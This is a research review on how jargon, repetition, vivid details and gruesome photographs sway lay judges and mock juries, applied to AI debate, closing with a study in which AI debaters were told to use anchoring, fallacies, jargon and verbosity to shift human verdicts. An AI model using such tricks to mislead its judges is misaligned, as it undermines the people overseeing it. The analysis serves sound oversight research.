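Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) compared positive and negative statements. People judged the positive ones truer, but repetition did not increase belief in one kind more than the other. The researchers were cautious about the repetition result because it rests on failing to find a difference. Mood probably explains some of the effect of repetition, but not all of it.

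### Jargon is hard to read but can still impress

If ease were all that mattered, jargon would always make a message less convincing, because unfamiliar terms slow readers down. It often does, but not always. In an experiment with 650 people, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) found in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* that jargon made information about new technologies harder to process, and that this difficulty made readers more resistant to persuasion. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*, Americans heard a speaker with either a standard American or a Hispanic accent. Jargon made both speakers harder to follow, but it reduced credibility only for the one with the Hispanic accent. Perhaps the accent added to the difficulty of the jargon, or perhaps listeners blamed that speaker for a difficulty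 they excused in the other.

Difficult wording can also count against a defendant. Temple Law School's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* discusses an experiment in which such wording nudged some participants towards guilty verdicts and left them less confident in their decisions. The suggested reason is that people mistook their discomfort with the language for a feeling about the defendant.

The most thorough evidence that jargon can impress people comes from nine experiments with 6,698 participants, reported in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025). In one task, participants rated explanations of why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A circular explanation only restated the fact ("Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light"). A complete one described how crushing the sugar produces static electricity, whose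 discharge leads to visible light. Minimal explanations fell between these. The researchers either added jargon, such as "charged leptons collide", or replaced some of the plain words with it.

| Explanation | Jargon | Change in satisfaction (points) | Change in comprehensibility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Circular | Replacing plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
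| Minimal | Added | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.60 |
| Minimal | Replacing plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Added | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Complete | Replacing plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

The ease account fits the comprehensibility ratings but not the rise in satisfaction with circular explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice something missing from a circular explanation and assume that the jargon supplies it. In a further experiment, readers reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for much of the rise in satisfaction. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" worked as well, so readers cannot have been learning anything from the words. When the researchers asked a follow-up question that a circular explanation could not answer, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55.

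These participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, not whether it was true, so a debate judge might find a technical explanation satisfying and still vote against it. Even so, the results suggest that jargon could help a debater hide a gap in a poor explanation, while a debater with a complete explanation would not need it.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Irrelevant science can hide a gap in an explanation in the same way. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people good or bad explanations of psychological phenomena, with or without logically irrelevant neuroscience. People rated the explanations higher when they included the neuroscience. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, the effect was larger for bad explanations, and experts thought the neuroscience made the good ones worse.

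*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested whether neuroscience explanations appeal to people because they are longer. People found longer explanations more satisfying, but neuroscience also had an effect independent of length. In an experiment with 159 people, a plain reference to the brain was as effective as neuroscience jargon, so the effect did not require technical vocabulary.

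Another of their experiments is closer to a debate because 255 people directly compared a good explanation with a bad one. They generally picked the good one, but not when only the bad one contained neuroscience. A debate would add an opponent who could point out that the neuroscience was irrelevant, which nobody did in this experiment.

In *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) describe the effects of neuroscience information as typically small or moderate, and some experiments have found none. They also note that the information does not change people's actual understanding.

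### When expertise explains more than ease

Readers may also take technical language as a sign that the writer is an expert. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made writers seem more expert whether their explanations were complete or circular, but it raised satisfaction only with the circular ones. An impression of expertise therefore cannot fully explain why satisfaction rose.

In other cases expertise is the better explanation. Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, gave 291 people short news reports of invented discoveries, such as stalactites that hum without anyone touching them. Some reports said that scientists could explain the phenomenon, and others said that they could not. On a five-point scale, readers' belief in the phenomenon averaged 3.13 when the report said scientists could explain it and 2.73 when it said they could not. The reports were about equally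 easy to read. Some of this increase in belief may be reasonable, because scientists are more likely to understand something that exists. But readers also rated their own understanding higher (3.11 versus 2.70), although none of the reports explained the phenomenon.

Readers also consider whether language suits its audience. *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon* describes an experiment in which people found heavy jargon more credible in an online forum for professionals and less credible in one that gave advice to the public. An expert who used little jargon seemed less competent, but more honest and benevolent. A debater's best style may therefore depend on whether the judge expects language meant for specialists or for laypeople.

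Some pictures are more credible when they are harder to take in. Skulmowski and Rey (2020), in *Visualizing pathogens*, showed 41 people computer-generated bacteria, one smooth and round and the other covered in irregular threads. People thought the threaded one was more accurate. In a second experiment, with 50 people, realistic shading and detail also made pictures more credible. Perhaps people expect real bacteria to look complicated. A picture would support a debater's claim only if it made people more confident in that claim, but neither irregular shapes nor realism made people more confident in the facts printed beside the pictures.

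### Repetition, sources and pictures together

A debate judge meets several of these cues at once. Nadarevic and colleagues varied three of them together and asked students to rate claims about subjects such as health and politics from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). In Norway, the credible sources were institutions and scientific journals, and the others were laypeople with no connection to the subject. In Germany, the sources were real and invented news outlets.

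| Change in average rating | 87 students, Norway | 91 students, Norway | 64 students, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible source instead of none | +0.30 | +0.38 | +0.41 |
| Lay or invented source instead of none | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.06 |
| Repeated claim instead of new | Not tested | +0.17 | +0.25 |
| Decorative picture instead of none | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

The source affected belief most, but repetition raised belief in claims from credible and doubtful sources by about the same amount. Knowing that a source was poor therefore did not protect people from the effect of hearing its claim twice. In many AI debates both sides are copies of the same model, so the judge cannot favour one as the better source. The judge would then have one less reason to resist repetition, unless the debaters cite sources whose quality the judge can compare.

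None of the three picture effects was significant. Nadarevic and colleagues chose sample sizes that could detect moderate effects, but photographs usually have a small effect, so the studies could have missed it. The results still suggest that a picture may not matter when the judge has better clues.

### Wording that helps the judge check a claim

Plain wording persuades partly because it helps people understand. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reports an experiment on video summaries of research. Viewers of the simpler versions understood the science better and found it more credible, according to the press release from idw, a German science news service. A judge who believes a claim more after understanding the argument for it is not necessarily making a mistake.

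Easy wording may also make judges too confident in their ability to evaluate a claim. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment on medical arguments written in either technical or familiar words. Readers of the familiar version agreed with the claims more, felt surer of their judgement and had less desire to consult an expert. The medical question was equally complicated in both versions, so a reliable answer still needed expertise. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) reports a survey of 1,192 people that did not find this overconfidence. Avoiding jargon made the author seem more honest and benevolent, and no less expert.

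Clear wording helps the judge of a debate when it gives them something to check. "Macadamias belong to the protea family and peaches to the rose family" is plain, and the opponent can dispute it or the judge can ask for a source. "Macadamias and peaches share deep natural roots" is just as easy to read, but it is too vague to refute, so its clarity is no reason to believe it.

Making arguments harder to read is not a reliable solution. Antes and colleagues cite research in which hard-to-read fonts led people to reconsider their first answers and answer more accurately. They add that later studies cast doubt on this, and that any benefit may come from unusual print attracting attention.

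### How large these effects are beside real evidence

Good evidence usually moves people more than presentation does. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, adding jargon to a circular explanation raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, less than half of the about 1.6 points by which complete explanations outscored circular ones. The comparison is approximate because the ratings came from separate groups of people.

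In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people agreed more with a scientifically accurate AI-generated dialogue (average rating 5.64) than with either of two pseudoscientific ones (4.09 and 4.03). The difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for repetition and 0.13 for the colour of print. The dialogues may have differed in more than their accuracy, so this is only a rough guide to how much true content influences people.

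The reasons people think of can affect their judgments even when the ease of finding those reasons does not. In the two experiments reported in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, people wrote down two or six reasons to trust or distrust a headline. Finding six was harder, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on how credible the headline seemed. Whether people had to argue for or against the headline changed their credibility ratings by about 1.3 points. This is encouraging for debate in one way, because it suggests that people who are busy with arguments may pay less attention to ease. But participants were assigned a side, so they were persuading themselves of whichever one they had to defend.

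These comparisons come from questions on which laypeople could see some difference between good and bad content. When that difference is hard to see, a small advantage in presentation can decide the verdict, as the earlier model of a judge shows. Suppose that only the dishonest debater's answer seems truer, by 0.5, which is about the size of the repetition effect but probably more than a real debate would produce. A judge with a discrimination of 2 would still choose correctly 86% of the time, down from 92%. For a judge with a discrimination of 0.3, accuracy would fall from 58% to 44%, which is below chance.

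## What happens in court, where the other side can answer

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody disputed the claim that people were judging. In a trial, two sides argue against each other, and often a jury of laypeople decides between them. Psychologists study these decisions with mock juries, in which people read or watch a case and give a verdict. Researchers can change one photograph or detail, keep the rest of the case the same, and measure how much the verdicts change.

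### Colourful and trivial details

In an experiment by Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980), people read arguments for and against a man accused of drunk driving. The researchers varied which side's arguments contained vivid details. In the plain version of one prosecution argument, the man knocked a bowl to the floor at a party. In the vivid version, the bowl held guacamole, which splattered over a white carpet. These details made little difference when people judged his guilt straight away. When they judged it again two days later, their opinions had moved towards the side with the vivid arguments, presumably because those were easier to remember.

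The judge of an AI debate usually decides as soon as the debate ends and can reread the arguments. This is closer to the situation where the details had little effect. Memory would matter more in a debate too long to reread.

Details can also make a witness seem more reliable. In the late 1980s Bell and Loftus gave mock jurors cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In a civil case, the side whose witness gave more detail gained credibility, and this affected how jurors divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, more detailed prosecution testimony affected judgements of guilt. Some jurors reasoned that a witness who remembered small things must also remember the culprit well. That inference may be wrong. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites an experiment by Wells and Leippe in which witnesses who correctly identified the culprit remembered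 peripheral details less accurately than other witnesses did.

The same article reports that Bell and Jones (1994) found no significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty in four studies. Both results could be right, since jurors may think that a detailed witness has a better memory but not that the witness is more honest. In an AI debate, detail should be an even weaker sign of reliability, because a language model can easily add it to either answer.

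### The dispute over vividness

Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the experiments on vividness and found little support for the popular idea that vivid messages are generally more persuasive. *A Behavioral Strategy to Nudge Young Adults to Adopt In-Person Counseling* reports that they suggested vividness might matter only when messages compete for people's attention. If so, a judge who reads both sides of a debate carefully would be better protected against vividness than one who skims.

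Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as vivid. An influential early definition included being emotionally interesting and provoking mental images. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* notes that these are effects on the audience, not features of the message, and attributes the inconclusive results to such problems of definition. Its example comes from an earlier experiment that compared a vivid warning of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents" with a plain warning that accidents would become more likely. The vivid warning also describes worse accidents, so people who found it more persuasive may have been responding to its content.

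Later researchers looked at which part of a message is vivid. Smith and Shaffer found that a vivid image made a message more persuasive if the image fitted the central theme, but had no significant effect if it conflicted with the theme. Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin concluded that vividness could help or hurt. It could hurt, for example, by distracting from the argument. A debater who describes the fire that destroyed a family's macadamia orchard may leave the judge thinking about the fire rather than how the nuts are classified.

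Conditions like these may not be dependable either. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviews 30 meta-analyses of choices such as whether to state a conclusion explicitly, or to describe a benefit as a gain or an avoided loss. It concludes that these choices usually have little effect on persuasion, and that specifying the conditions in which they should work does not make the choices reliable.

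### Gruesome photographs

Photographs of wounds are an extreme case of vivid evidence. *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) tested their effect on 102 Australian students who judged a murder case. According to a university press release, *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007), the conviction rates were 41.2% with gruesome photographs, 38.2% with neutral ones and 8.8% with none. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only 34 students, and 8.8% is three of them.

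Neutral photographs had almost the same effect as gruesome ones, although the press release emphasises that gruesome evidence can make jurors up to five times more likely to convict. This fits the idea that the photographs worked partly by making the prosecution's story easier to picture, as in the truthiness experiments. Jurors may also have treated photographs from a real murder case as evidence. Emotion seems to have mattered too. Students who saw the gruesome photographs were angrier at the defendant than those who saw none, and this anger statistically accounted for some of the extra weight they gave to the prosecution's evidence. Gruesome wording in the testimony did not affect convictions.

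The press release also describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which did report an effect of wording. In it, 68 students read either a gruesome or a milder version of a murder case. Of those who read the gruesome version, 34.4% convicted the defendant, compared with 13.9% of those who read the milder one. But the two versions described different crimes. In the gruesome version the killer had tortured the victim for over half an hour, while in the milder one the victim died from a stabbing. The difference in convictions therefore cannot show the effect of presentation alone.

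Other researchers found weaker effects or none. Nemeth (2002), in *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making*, tried to replicate a Canadian experiment in which gruesome photographs had nearly doubled convictions. Nemeth found no effect on verdicts in either of two experiments, although in the second the more gruesome photographs led to more death sentences. The first experiment is hard to interpret because participants did not find the supposedly gruesome evidence any more gruesome than the rest.

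van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025), in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt*, describe the same problem in an American experiment with 532 students. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues, which found that gruesome photographs lead to more guilty verdicts than neutral ones, but only by a small margin. The difference is larger when the comparison is with no photographs at all. Most of the experiments that van Doorn and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 50 people in each condition, which makes both the dramatic results and the null results unreliable.

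They considered two experiments by Jessica Salerno, which had 193 and 354 online participants, the strongest. Gruesome photographs raised convictions when shown in colour but not in black and white. In the second experiment, Salerno also varied the strength of the defence case. According to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*, participants who had seen the colour photographs were less affected by whether the defence was strong or weak.

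This result matters more for debate than a general rise in convictions, which could come from response bias alone. Jurors who respond less to a good defence have also become worse at telling strong cases from weak ones, and they are less affected by the opponent's reply, the safeguard that debate depends on.

*The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020) found signs of a similar process in a civil case. The 211 mock jurors read about a driver who had lost a leg when a guardrail pierced his car. Both sides agreed on the injury and its immediate cause, and disputed only whether the manufacturer had knowingly made the guardrail unsafe. A photograph of the severed leg therefore had little or no bearing on that question.

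Jurors who saw the photograph felt more disgust. The more disgusted jurors agreed more with the driver's arguments and less with the manufacturer's, even on points unrelated to the injury, and were more likely to hold the manufacturer liable. The photograph did not affect the amount of damages, and showing it in black and white made no significant difference this time. The link between disgust and the verdict is a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign how disgusted each juror felt. Jurors who already blamed the manufacturer may have found the injury more disgusting.

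Emotional statements have also had mixed effects. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* describes a review of experiments on statements about how a crime affected the victim or the victim's family. The statements had no effect in 17 of 24 death-penalty experiments, but they led to harsher punishment in five of seven experiments on other sentences. Counting results this way can miss a small effect.

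### Excluding evidence and telling jurors to ignore it

Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. The notes to the rule define unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one. A photograph may be both useful and prejudicial, so the judge has to estimate how it will affect the jury.

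Courts often admit photographs. Salerno and Phalen describe an Arizona murder case in which the prosecution showed six photographs of the victim's injuries. The appeal court ruled that two were irrelevant but harmless, because jurors had already seen the other four. In an Australian case, a judge admitted photographs of a body partly on the grounds that people see plenty of blood on television.

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge can tell them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to disregard it did not eliminate the effect.

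Instructions may still help in some cases. *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009) reports two experiments in which mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was ordinary, but not when it was unusual. Sklansky (2013) argues that lawyers are too pessimistic, and that instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. If unusual material is harder to ignore, instructions may be least useful against the details a debater most wants the judge to remember.

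Psychologists offer two main explanations for why instructions to disregard evidence fail. Trying not to think about something can keep it in mind, especially when a person is busy with other evidence. Jurors may also resent being told what they may consider, and so pay more attention to the forbidden evidence. In a 1950s study at the University of Chicago, mock jurors who heard that the defendant had insurance awarded more money when the judge told them to disregard the insurance than when nobody objected.

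Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried to improve on the usual instruction. Mock jurors read about a defendant who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and they also learned of an old conviction that the law did not allow them to consider. The researchers tested four additions to the judge's instruction:

- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak.
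- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant.
- Jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors wrote advice to help future jurors do so.

In the first experiment, with 322 people, the estimated chance of a "not guilty" vote was 48% with none of the additions and 60% with all four. Only the four-way combination had a significant effect. The researchers did not correct for testing many combinations, and 15 independent tests have about an even chance of producing at least one significant result by accident.

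The second experiment, with 624 people, compared the full package with the usual instruction. The odds of conviction were 1.47 times as high with the instruction alone as with the full package, a difference that was significant only in a one-sided test. The instruction by itself made no significant difference, but the old conviction had not significantly affected verdicts either, so there may have been no bias for the instruction to remove.

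### What an opponent can do

A defence lawyer can question the prosecution's motives, but a judge cannot, because a judge must appear impartial. Sandberg and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the defence lawyer cast doubt on why the press or the prosecution had brought up incriminating information. Jurors who heard this convicted at about the same rate as jurors who had never heard the information. In Sandberg and colleagues' own experiment, raising this suspicion had no significant effect by itself. Other researchers found that mock jurors convicted less often when they learned that a wiretap was unreliable than when they learned that the police had obtained it illegally. An opponent in an AI debate could similarly explain why a picture is not evidence, instead of only objecting that it breaks a rule.

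In The Jury Expert, a publication on trial advocacy, the trial consultant Jason Barnes describes how to attack a decorative picture. Suppose a plaintiff claims that the defendant agreed to a contract by phone, and illustrates the claim with a photograph of two men shaking hands. Barnes would tell the jury that the two sides never met or shook hands, and that the claim was as unreal as the picture. The photograph would then damage the plaintiff's credibility.

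Barnes also describes a picture that would be harder to challenge, a photograph of the defendant beside a list of the contract's terms, each one ticked. It subtly suggests that the defendant agreed to the terms without depicting an event that never happened. Barnes recommends this kind of picture to plaintiffs, but this is a practitioner's opinion, not an experimental result. In the same article, Newman and the law professor Neal Feigenson note that nobody had yet tested how merely decorative photographs affect legal judgements.

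The opponent could also respond with pictures. Park and Feigenson (2013) tested the use of slides in opening statements by one side, both sides or neither. Slides influenced mock jurors' decisions most when only one side used them. This fits the finding that photographs affect belief through contrast, but the slides presented statistical evidence, so they may have helped jurors understand it. Park and Lee (2020), in *Effects of Computer-Generated Visual Evidence on Mock Jurors' Legal Judgments*, found that people held a defendant more liable when they saw visual evidence, even though they could tell illustrative evidence from substantive evidence. A picture may therefore still affect people who recognise that it is only an illustration.

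The best evidence that a reply can help concerns weak science rather than pictures. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had 192 students form 32 juries and listen to a case about whether chemicals at work had caused a man's cancer. One expert relied on a well-designed study of rats, and the other on a study with no control group. All the juries heard lawyers question the experts' qualifications and fees. Half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study.

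Jurors who heard about the flaws were more confident in the verdict that the better study supported. After deliberating, they rated the weaker expert's credibility at an average of 3.52 out of 6, compared with 4.36 among the other jurors. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that laypeople can use a specific criticism they might not have thought of themselves. It also suggests that debaters should attack the opponent's evidence and not only the opponent.

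### What carries over to AI debate

An AI debate resembles a trial in that two sides argue and a lay judge chooses between them. Civil cases are the closer comparison because jurors generally decide which side's account is more likely. In a criminal case, jurors can think the defendant is probably guilty and still acquit, so a photograph may raise convictions by lowering the amount of proof they demand. It can't have that effect on a debate judge who only has to pick the more likely answer.

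Mock-jury experiments resemble debates less than real trials do, because the jurors usually read or hear a fixed script. The defence cannot notice that a photograph is swaying them and change its argument. An AI debater could respond to the particular picture and to the judge's questions. The experiments may therefore overstate how much vivid material influences a judge who hears a good reply, although Salerno's result with colour photographs suggests that some judges would give that reply too little weight.

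In court, a presiding judge can keep evidence from the people deciding the case, but AI debates usually have no one in that role. The two sides in court also disclose much of their evidence before the trial, which gives each side time to challenge the other's. But in the debates of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, neither side sees the other's opening statement in advance.

Real jurors also deliberate, while the judge of a debate often works alone. Van Doorn and colleagues think discussion could either reduce the influence of emotion or make jurors cling to their first impressions. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene concluded that deliberation improved accuracy only when jurors had heard about the flaws in the weaker study. But average accuracy rose by about 1.2 points on a 22-point scale whether or not they had, so this conclusion depends on the researchers' statistical model. Many mock-jury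 experiments record individual verdicts without deliberation, which makes them a better guide to a lone debate judge than to a real jury.

Finally, lawyers and consultants learn which pictures work, as Barnes's advice shows, but they see a limited number of cases and often have to guess why a jury decided as it did. Developers could train an AI debater automatically on thousands of verdicts, rewarding it after each win. No mock-jury experiment has tested vivid material that an advocate refined through such training.

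## A direct test: rhetorical tricks in AI debates

On their project page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu and colleagues describe a test of whether rhetorical tricks sway people who judge debates between AI models. They gave one debater a trick, gave its opponent the same trick in another version of the debate, and checked whether the winner changed.

### Four mysteries and 68 debates

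The debates were about four short detective stories from a website where readers vote on who is guilty. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect who got the most reader votes. Both debaters had the full story and were told not to invent facts.

Each debate had six turns, with the two sides alternating. In the first two turns, the debaters recounted the case, each choosing facts that helped its own side but accusing nobody. They made their accusations in the next two turns and answered each other's in the last two.

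For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues generated one baseline debate without tricks. They then rewrote one debater's accusation and rebuttal to include a manipulation, leaving the opening turns and all of the opponent's turns unchanged. They made two versions of each of four manipulations for each side, which gave 17 debates per story, including the baseline, and 68 in total.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all of them for reading implausibly fast. Of the remaining 369 judges, 72 read a baseline debate and 297 read a manipulated one. Each judge read only one debate, had not seen the original story, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they chose the side that accused the real culprit.

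### The four manipulations

- **Anchoring** is the tendency to judge later information by comparison with whatever came first. The debater made one early reason the reference point for the case and returned to it in the rebuttal.
- **Fallacies** are errors of reasoning that can pass for good arguments. The researchers used seven, including misrepresenting the opponent's claim and assuming that one event caused another because it happened earlier.
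- **Jargon** meant describing ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical language.
- **Verbosity** meant a longer argument, with an additional reason and the facts to support it.

Jargon and fallacies did not change the debater's evidence. Anchoring changed the argument's structure as well as its wording, and verbosity added evidence. A judge who changes a verdict because of a second relevant reason is not necessarily making a mistake, so any effect of verbosity may be partly legitimate persuasion.

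### How far the verdicts moved

Liu and colleagues called the debater who spoke first Side A and the other Side B. If *p* is the probability that a judge chooses Side A, their model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β*X*

where *X* is +1 if Side A used a manipulation, −1 if Side B did, and 0 in a baseline debate. The constant α reflects any general preference for Side A. The coefficient β measures how strongly a manipulation attracts votes, and the model assumes that this is the same for both sides and all four stories. The estimates were 0.45 for α and 0.37 for β, and β differed significantly from zero (*p* = .002).

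Liu and colleagues used the model to convert β into percentage points. They estimated that 69.3% of judges choose Side A when it uses a manipulation and 52.0% when Side B does. The difference counts the manipulation's effect twice, once for each side, so they halved it. This gave a shift of 8.6 points towards the side using the manipulation, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

For a judge who would otherwise be at 50%, a manipulation multiplies the odds of choosing the dishonest debater by about 1.4, raising the probability to 59%. If the same multiplier applies to more confident judges, a manipulation by the dishonest debater lowers a judge's probability of choosing the honest debater from 90% to 86%. In the model of a debate judge described earlier, a guessing judge reaches 59% when one answer seems truer by about 0.3 standard deviations. This shift is somewhat larger than the typical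 effect of a photograph and smaller than that of repetition, although those figures come from very different tasks.

Judges were right 51% of the time in the baseline debates and 52% in the manipulated ones. Average accuracy hardly changed because the manipulations helped the honest side about as often as the dishonest one. But the published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the honest debater used the manipulation and about 43% when the dishonest debater did.

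These judges were almost guessing even without manipulation. With easier mysteries, the same tricks would probably have changed fewer verdicts.

The comparison with the baseline debates is less clear. Judges chose Side A 70.8% of the time in those debates, 66.9% when Side A used a manipulation and 49.7% when Side B did. These figures suggest that the manipulations helped only Side B, which spoke second. But with 72 baseline judges, the 70.8% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is also compatible with equal effects on both sides. The main result therefore rests on the 17-point difference between the two groups that read manipulated debates. That difference is weaker evidence that a trick works better than an ordinary argument.

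The separate estimates for the four manipulations were similar:

| Manipulation | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four effects was significant alone. With about 74 judges for each manipulation, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 16 points or more. Liu and colleagues also found no evidence that the effects differed in size, but with a sample this small, they could easily have missed a difference.

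Jargon and fallacies are a better test than the other two manipulations of whether judges respond to something other than evidence. Their average effect is a shift of about 7 points, with a rough interval from just below zero to 15. This is close to the overall result, but because the interval includes zero, jargon and fallacies may have had no effect on their own.

### Few judges spotted the manipulation

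After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the arguments. Of those who read a baseline debate, 49% reported noticing some bias, compared with 55% of those who read a manipulated one. Only 30% of the latter group correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the type of manipulation. Verbosity was the easiest type to recognise, at 21%, compared with 8% for each of the others.

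Judges who correctly identified which side had used the biased argument had chosen that side less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a bias may lead people to discount the argument. But the judges answered these questions after giving their verdicts, so rejecting an argument may also have made them more inclined to call it biased. Some correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

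Judges were about as accurate when they named the manipulated side as when they did not (52% against 51%). This is unsurprising because the manipulated side in this experiment was right about half the time, so a judge who distrusted every argument containing jargon would sometimes have rejected the truth.

Experience didn't seem to help either. Judges who said they were familiar with the particular manipulation chose the manipulated side as often as those who were not. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side.

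### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. The gap was wider in the baseline debates, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that speaking first is an advantage and say their design separates this effect from others.

The honest debater spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the effect of speaking order can't be separated from differences between the stories. Judges may have done better when the honest debater spoke first because those mysteries were easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the honest debater spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others.

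Two other results in the same paper suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In the stories where the honest debater would later speak first, 82% and 58% of the website's readers voted that the real culprit was guilty, compared with 88% and 66% in the others. Those readers had the full text, so the stories where human judges did worst were, if anything, slightly easier. Six AI models also judged the baseline debates. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the honest debater spoke first and 8 of 12 when he or she spoke second, the opposite of the human pattern.

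Speaking order therefore probably influenced the human judges, but four stories are too few to show by how much. Whether speaking first or second helps may also depend on the debate, because Carro and colleagues designed theirs to avoid giving the second speaker an advantage. A better test would have judges read the same debate with the order reversed.

This problem does not affect the main result. Liu and colleagues applied every manipulation to both sides of every story, so a story's difficulty or speaking order cannot explain the shift towards the manipulated side.

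### Judges who cited physical evidence

The researchers could classify the written explanations of 242 judges. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's behaviour or opportunity to commit the crime. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards physical evidence might help, but they acknowledge that the pattern could be due to the stories used.

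Nearly all the explanations that cited physical evidence came from two stories, and judges who cited such evidence did better than the others in only one of them. In the necklace story, the culprit was a guest whose pointed heels left dents in the bedroom carpet, and the innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while the other judges were right in 4 of 16. Many of the judges who were wrong had focused on the colonel's pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%).

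The necklace story shows why "look at the physical evidence" would be uncertain advice. The colonel's large pockets are as physical as the dents, and they are easy to picture. But the dents place someone in the bedroom, while the pockets show only that he could have carried a necklace.

Judges who cited physical evidence also showed no sign of resisting the manipulations better. They chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, compared with 62% among all judges who explained a verdict on a manipulated debate. Only eight judges of manipulated debates based their decision on an inconsistency in the story or testimony, and two of them chose the manipulated side. Checking for contradictions may be a better defence, but eight people are too few to establish that.

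### How far the result reaches

The main difference from a real debate is that the opponent could not react to the manipulation. The researchers left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent rebutted the original accusation and could not translate the jargon, name the fallacy or dispute the additional reason in a verbose argument. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judges even when the other side has the opportunity to respond, but in their debates the other side could respond only to the original accusation. Like the mock-jury experiments, which used fixed scripts, the debates leave open how much a good reply would reduce the effect.

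The experiment also had no condition with a single adviser, so it cannot show whether debate makes people more or less vulnerable to these tricks than consultancy does.

The researchers selected the manipulations for their effect, so they were not typical examples of jargon or verbosity. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version. This selection probably raised the estimate, and it may have favoured versions that happened to be better argued for unrelated reasons. However, training would also favour whatever wins. The study doesn't show whether AI systems would learn such tricks through training, because the researchers explicitly told the debaters to use them.

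Another AI model graded the quality of the debates, including their evidence and logic. Each side needed at least 27 out of 30 points to pass, and the debates with deliberate fallacies passed. The grader either missed the fallacies or hardly penalised them, so this kind of quality check would not have protected the judges.

The judges had few ways to check what they read. Unlike the judges in the experiments by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, they could not ask questions, see which quotations were genuine or request another round. They also had less reason to be careful, because only 50 cents was at stake. A judge with more time and better tools might be harder to sway.

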